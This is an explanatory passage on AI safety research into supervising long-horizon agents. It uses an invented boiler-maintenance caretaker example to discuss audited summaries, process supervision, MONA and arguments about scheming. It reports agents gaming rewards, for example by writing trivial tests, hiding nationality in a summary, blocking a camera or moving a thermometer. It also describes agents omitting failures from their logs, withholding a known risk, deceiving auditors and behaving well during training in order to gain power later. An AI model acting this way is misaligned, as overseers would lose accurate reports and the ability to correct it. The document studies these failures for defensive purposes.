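If the summaries draw on the agent's own log, the agent can also influence the verdict through what it records. The simulated installer did this when it learned to suppress error messages, and a caretaker could leave the cancelled visit out of its log. High agreement between model judges and people doesn't rule out this problem, because both may be judging from the same incomplete record. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), people saw exactly what the model judge saw, which makes the comparison between them fair but can't reveal what was missing from the record.

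Leike and colleagues treat interference with the reward model's observations as a security problem that a more accurate reward model may not solve. The summaries should therefore start from meter readings, invoices and tenants' messages that the agent can't edit. Leaving out the agent's own account may reduce judges' accuracy only slightly. When Wang, Gu and colleagues added the agent's reasoning to the screenshots, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for one judge and did not rise for another.

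They also found that 16 fairly sharp screenshots led to better verdicts than 192 blurred ones at about the same cost. Using fewer, sharper screenshots is a reasonable way to save money when the final screen shows whether a phone task worked. But 16 days drawn at random from a year would include the day of the skipped visit only 4% of the time.

### A layout for one year

The following invented layout combines these procedures for a designer who wants to compare the yearly records of 100 caretaker agents, each in its own building.

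| Stage | What happens | Amount per building |
|---|---|---|
| Week | A model turns the raw record into a summary of up to 200 words | 52 summaries |
| Quarter | A model condenses 13 weekly summaries into up to 400 words | 4 summaries |
| Year | A rater reads the quarterly summaries of two buildings and picks the better year | 4 summaries, read beside another building's 4 |
| Checks | A person compares the raw record with the weekly summary | 1 random week per quarter, plus any week in which a service fell due but didn't happen |

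The quarterly step shortens the text by a factor of about 6.5, within the range of 5 to 10 that Wu and colleagues aimed for. There is no yearly summary, because a rater can read eight quarterly summaries in about 15 minutes and another round of summarizing would only add errors.

The rater receives a table of totals, such as spending, complaints and hours below 19 degrees, and a list of services that have fallen due under the manufacturer's schedule. Both go to the rater directly rather than through a summary. Summaries tend to report events, so without the list even a careful one could omit a skipped visit. A service stays on the list until the engineer's invoice arrives, carrying over into the next year's record if necessary, because a visit skipped in June may lead to a failure the following March.

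Most years with a skipped boiler visit pass without a failure, so the list shows each overdue item with its failure rate from old maintenance records.

The random checks are meant to find problems that aren't on any list. Someone picks the weeks once the quarter has ended, so the agent can't behave differently in the weeks that get checked. In one building, the chance of checking any particular week is 1 in 13, or about 8%. But if every caretaker has the same habit of hiding something in one week of the year, checks in 38 buildings have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

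The same figure determines the minimum penalty. If a false entry gains the agent 1 unit, as hiding a skipped visit would, the designer has to subtract more than 13 units for each one discovered. With a smaller penalty, the agent gains on average from false entries. If a check instead finds an honest mistake in a summary, the model should rewrite that quarter's summaries, and raters should repeat the comparisons that used them.

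If checking a week takes an hour, the random checks take 400 hours for all 100 buildings, compared with 5,200 hours for reading everything. Raters can reuse each record in many comparisons. Collecting 700 answers, as many as Christiano and colleagues used for a robot task, would take another 175 hours.

The checks are weakest against harm that is both slow and unexpected. A checker who opens the record for one week of a slightly cold winter will find that the summary matches it. That kind of harm can show up only in the totals, and only if somebody thought to measure the temperature.

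## Approving plans in advance instead of judging outcomes

Waiting, simulating and summarising are all attempts to show a rater the consequences of an agent's actions. In process supervision, the rater instead judges a step before its consequences unfold, and the agent's reward depends only on that judgement. The boiler agent would receive its reward on the day it proposed the service visit, and a flood nine months later would not change it. This method relies on foresight feedback, with as much help for the rater as the designer can provide.

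### Trusting work before anyone has seen the result

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written while their organisation, Ought, was building an AI research assistant. They point out that people often trust work without having seen how similar work turned out. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

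Their practical argument is that nobody can collect many outcomes for a thirty-year forecast, so AI trained on outcomes will learn to hold people's attention sooner than it learns to advise on long-term policy. They also argue that such a system will eventually game the measure of success if that is easier than succeeding.

One example is an AI business adviser. If it learns from outcomes, it will recommend whatever decisions tend to precede high returns, whereas if it learns from process, it will recommend what a supervisor with good analytical tools endorses beforehand. A mixed version could use predicted returns to choose between options that the supervisor likes equally well.

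Process supervision requires someone to break a long task into short steps that make sense by themselves. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that systems trained end to end on results had replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison using school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a language model in several ways, then measured how often its final answers were wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

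| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on human verdicts on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last two rows, the reward model also picked the best of 96 attempts at each problem, which accounts for much of the improvement. Imitating human solutions hardly reduced wrong answers but greatly reduced faulty reasoning behind right answers. The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway, since its output matched human verdicts on steps 85% of the time but matched its own training labels only 77%. People often disagreed about which steps were wrong, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

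These models are long out of date, but Uesato and colleagues note a limitation that still matters. In mathematics, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards sound reasoning. This doesn't hold for boilers, because a skipped visit is followed by a warm winter nine times in ten, which means a wrong step usually still leads to a right answer.

### Cutting the link to later rewards

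Judging every step isn't enough by itself, because an ordinary learning algorithm still adds up rewards over time. It will favour an early step that makes later rewards easier to get, even if the step does so by weakening the checks made by the overseer (the rater, together with any helpers and tools). *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this link between early steps and later rewards. Each step is optimized only for its immediate reward, while the overseer looks much further ahead when deciding whether to approve it.

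In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

The sum contains all the later rewards up to the last step, $T$. Under MONA, the agent maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training repeats four steps:

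1. The agent takes or proposes one step.
2. The overseer scores its immediate result and its expected usefulness, without seeing what it later leads to.
3. The software treats this step as a complete run and makes well-scored steps more likely.
4. The agent continues from its new situation, and later scores don't affect how the software judges earlier steps.

A visit has an immediate reward of −1, and an overseer who knows the boiler's true risk gives it an approval of 0. Skipping the visit has an immediate reward of 0 and an approval of −5. The agent can learn to book the visit without a long horizon or a record of failures, because the overseer has already done the credit assignment. Knox and colleagues recommend a similarly short-sighted agent to avoid loops when using learned advantages. MONA makes the agent short-sighted to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward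 hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward for an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

Suppose the caretaker moves a thermometer next to a radiator in October, which loses 0.1 units. The caretaker then underheats the flats all winter while the readings look normal, and saves 3 units of fuel. Ordinary training adds these up to 2.9 and encourages the October move. Under MONA, the move loses 0.1 units and gains approval only if the overseer sees some use for it, so the overseer doesn't have to suspect a trick for training to discourage it.

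MONA does not prevent tricks that work within a single step. When the caretaker cleaned the rust off a neglected boiler, the rater's forecast improved immediately, so MONA would encourage the cleaning too. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that single-step tricks are easier to detect and that designers should make steps small enough for overseers to judge accurately.

### Tests on small tasks

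Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, two with a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model and one in a simple grid world.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a program, then write the program and earn reward for passing them | Wrote trivial tests and programs that passed them but did badly on independent tests | Wrote more varied tests and did better on independent tests |
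| Summarise a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the summary's tone and decided almost perfectly | Reached about 70% accuracy, the best possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

In one programming problem, which was to sort a list, the agent given ordinary training wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times with an already sorted list. In the loan task, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly by design. After ordinary training, changing only the nationality on an application made the agent's decisions much worse, while the MONA agent's decisions stayed the same.

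Both methods used the same rewards in the language-model tasks, so the difference came from whether later rewards influenced earlier steps. But the overseer's preferences also mattered. In a podcast interview with David Lindner of the MONA team, Filan (2025) objected that if tests earn reward only for being correct, trivial tests score as well as thorough ones, so nothing in MONA discourages trivial tests. Lindner replied that the automatic rater probably slightly preferred thorough tests, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. He thought this was probably the main reason MONA avoided trivial tests, and said the team hadn't tried the experiment with a reward for correctness alone.

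The team expects the first step of a multi-step trick to look odd to an overseer. Moving a thermometer next to a radiator does look odd, but skipping a service visit just looks like saving money. MONA therefore protects against the thermometer trick far better than against ordinary neglect whose harm the overseer underestimates.

In the loan experiment, the results hardly changed when the team accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality in the summary. The penalty therefore can't explain why the agent hid nationality. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended not to mention it.

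There is little independent evidence. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the code for the camera task and reports that the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA. These figures come from results the original team had released, so they aren't an independent replication. Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In the best of these runs, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have had too little training.

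### How much the overseer may know about results

For MONA to work, approval must not depend on what the agent's action leads to. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used that decision's score as approval. The agent soon learned to slip nationality into its summaries again, because this improved the copy's decisions.

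They rank possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Applied to the boiler | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, assuming the overseer takes over | Would the visit help the overseer run the building? | Restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Forecast, assuming the agent continues | Would the visit help, given how the agent will probably act? | The overseer may misjudge the risk |
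| Forecast by a stronger predictor | Engineers or a prediction market estimate the loss | The predictor may foresee a good score without revealing the trick behind it |
| Simulation with the overseer in charge | The overseer runs the simulated building | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Simulation with the agent in charge | The agent runs the simulated building | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
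| The real outcome | Wait nine months | Becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues therefore think that foresight feedback, combined with better tools for detecting single-step tricks, will be safer for future superhuman systems than the hindsight feedback Liang and colleagues recommend. The choice depends on which error the designer fears more. Hindsight feedback can correct an overseer who wrongly thinks the boiler's risk is 1%, which approval in advance does not do. But an agent that outsmarts its overseers could learn to produce outcomes that only look good, and hindsight feedback would then reward it.

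A designer can also train the agent on outcomes within a fixed number of steps and use approval for everything later. In the camera task, increasing that number made the agent more capable but also more likely to block the camera. With daily steps, the number would have to be 270 for training to include a real boiler failure, and training would then also reinforce any trick that raised the reward within nine months.

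### What approval in advance gives up

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't maximise the total. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would be very unlikely to have approved it in advance.

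An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well things would go if an expert took over after the current step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an overseer knows the boiler's true risk but keeps forgetting to book visits. The overseer still approves a visit when the agent proposes one, so the agent books it and does better than the overseer would. But if the overseer wrongly believes the risk is 1%, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent learns to skip the visit.

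In a post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent could work faster than people, or propose new strategies and explain why they would succeed. Overseers could spend thousands of hours on research before approving a step. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

### Why Byrnes doubts it

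Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the idea to Byrnes, who assessed it in 2023. A member of the MONA team later confirmed in the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues that it was the same idea.

In the version Byrnes describes, the AI thinks for a limited time in a sealed environment, without internet access or human contact. It then proposes a step in the real world, such as sending an email. Auditors stop it at a small share of these proposals and judge those without carrying them out. Each verdict applies only to what the AI did since its previous proposal. The auditors don't need to understand how the AI thinks.

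Byrnes agrees that this solves one important problem. Under ordinary training, an AI might gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, do better at its task as a result, and so learn to seek more. If reward never depends on real-world consequences, training can't reinforce power-seeking in this way. The AI still learns to make its proposals look better than they are, and may come to deceive its auditors. Karnofsky argues that this tendency wouldn't lead an AI to escape human control, and Byrnes tentatively agrees.

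They disagree more about the goals the AI might develop. To produce good proposals, the AI has to plan, invent strategies and predict auditors' verdicts. Auditors care about the future, so the AI's own expectations about the future help it make those predictions. Byrnes thinks it will probably come to want some of those futures for their own sake. Training strengthens these desires as long as they lead to proposals that auditors like. Training would discourage the AI from giving up approval now for something it wanted later, but a sufficiently capable AI might succeed at its first attempt.

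Karnofsky considers this danger noticeably less likely than the one process supervision removes. Byrnes finds that optimism plausible for an AI trained almost entirely to imitate human text, because such an AI would tend to plan in human ways. But he doubts that this training could produce the most powerful AI.

Byrnes's stronger objection is that a powerful AI trained this way might achieve very little, for three reasons:

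- **Missing context.** An AI designing an aeroplane may propose asking a supplier how it tempers its bolts. An auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell whether that question matters more than a thousand similar ones. Finding out could take nearly as much work as redoing the project.
- **Hidden uncertainty.** A caretaker may propose a pressure test because it is unsure about a valve, or because auditors tend to like pressure tests. The auditors can check whether they are unsure themselves, but not whether the agent is.
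- **Unexplained insight.** Auditors will tend to reject a good step if they can't see why it is good, as with Move 37. More thorough audits reduce this loss but don't eliminate it.

Another commenter raised a similar objection, suggesting that an agent trained to use a computer would learn steps that look good but accomplish nothing. A member of the MONA team replied that if an overseer approves a wrong click while the agent is booking a restaurant, the overseer will see the wrong page and approve going back, so the agent might be inefficient but needn't be useless. The team member also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each step. This is a good answer for mistakes that show at once, but after a skipped boiler visit everything looks normal for the next nine months.

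The proof that MONA can outperform an expert doesn't settle the dispute either, because it assumes accurate approval, which Byrnes doubts auditors can provide. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about a project with months of accumulated context.

Byrnes's doubts rest on his picture of brain-like AGI, and he warns that they may not apply to language models. In his view, process supervision might have had no drawback, or even been an advantage, for the AI systems of 2023, which were poor at learning from their mistakes, but a brain-like AGI would depend on such learning. Under process supervision, it could still learn from experience to predict a boiler failure, but no reward would teach it to care about one. Its designers would also have to interrupt its learning at every proposal, so that its value function never passed a later reward back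 to an earlier step. Byrnes stresses how unnatural this would make the agent, since even an employee who doesn't care about a project knows that a performance review is coming.

### Training periods and long-term goals

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) offers another reason to keep the training horizon short. It examines whether an AI might behave well during training to gain power later. Such an AI would need goals that extend beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards its actions.

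Carlsmith points out that training penalises an AI that gives up reward within the episode for something much later, unless it is behaving well for strategic reasons. He still finds it plausible that longer episodes make long-term goals more likely. An AI with such goals may need many habits of thought about the future, along with suitable beliefs and patterns of attention, and long episodes would develop more of these. He suggests more speculatively that long episodes might also get an AI to think more about what happens after they end, which would make it easier for the AI to form goals about that.

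If he is right, a caretaker trained one step at a time would be safer than one trained on nine-month outcomes, and faster to train because nobody has to wait for those outcomes. But the argument is a conjecture, and it applies less clearly to MONA than to a simple short task. An agent that wins approval for good nine-month plans must still think nine months ahead, even if it receives its reward the same day. Byrnes's worry about wants that grow out of planning therefore remains. MONA removes the direct reward for pursuing later results, but the agent may still acquire the habits of thought that Carlsmith describes.

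### Comparing two maintenance plans

Suppose a rater reads two written plans for the boiler that differ only in the service visit. The comparison takes minutes, and none of the building's other costs obscure the difference. As with the clips, though, a rater who knows the true risk from old maintenance records picks the plan with the visit 98% of the time, and one who believes the risk is 1% picks it 38% of the time. If the plan without a visit falsely claims that the boiler has passed an inspection, the rater may put the risk at zero and then picks the plan with the visit 27% of the time.

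The false claim works within a single step, so MONA would reward it. The failure rate and any inspection results must therefore come from a source the agent can't alter, such as the engineer's own records.

An agent that knows the true risk won't necessarily report it. If a rater believes the risk is 1% and scores each plan on its own, skipping the visit scores −0.5. Revealing the true risk and proposing the visit scores −1, so the agent scores higher by staying silent. If the rater instead scores how much a plan improves on doing nothing, the agent gains by exaggerating the risk.

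Showing the rater two plans together reduces this problem, because a warning in one plan also changes how the rater judges the other. An honest warning then raises the chance that the rater chooses the visit from 38% to 98%. But an exaggerated warning would also make the rater more likely to choose an unnecessary visit, so the rater still needs independent figures.

Raters can use old records under MONA as long as the records describe other caretakers' decisions. They could first learn from past cases, forecasting each outcome before seeing it, and then approve the agent's plans in advance. The agent would still learn only from their approval. A new flood could also improve the raters' forecasts for other buildings without changing the reward for the decision that led to the flood.

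### When the plan changes

Approving a plan in January doesn't ensure that an engineer comes in June, so the designer also has to reward the agent for carrying the plan out. If that reward reinforced how the agent writes plans, the agent would learn to write plans that are easy to keep, just as the programming agent wrote tests that were easy to pass. It might promise to "monitor the boiler" instead of promising a visit by 30 June. Under MONA, the overseer judges the plan when the agent proposes it, and later judges separately whether the agent has booked the engineer.

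Each change to the plan then needs its own approval, and a series of small changes can undo it. Suppose postponing the visit by a month avoids 0.1 units of disruption but adds just over 1 percentage point to the risk, an expected loss of about 0.56 units. A rater who thinks one month makes no difference to the risk will slightly prefer to postpone, and will again the next month. After nine postponements, the full 10% risk has built up, although nobody approved skipping the visit.

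This can happen without the agent intending it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful sequence may consist of steps that each seem best to the overseer. An agent might also choose a step that commits it to a course its overseers haven't considered, although MONA gives it no incentive to do so. In the boiler example, the rater should compare each revised plan with the original approved plan, and check how long the visit is overdue and what risk has built up since.

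Some changes can't wait for approval. If a pipe bursts at night, the agent has to shut off the water at once. The original plan can include rules for these cases, such as calling an engineer whenever the pressure falls below a set level. The rater can approve these rules in advance and check afterwards that the agent used them only when they applied. The pressure reading should come from a sealed sensor, because an agent that could alter the reading could decide when the rules applied.
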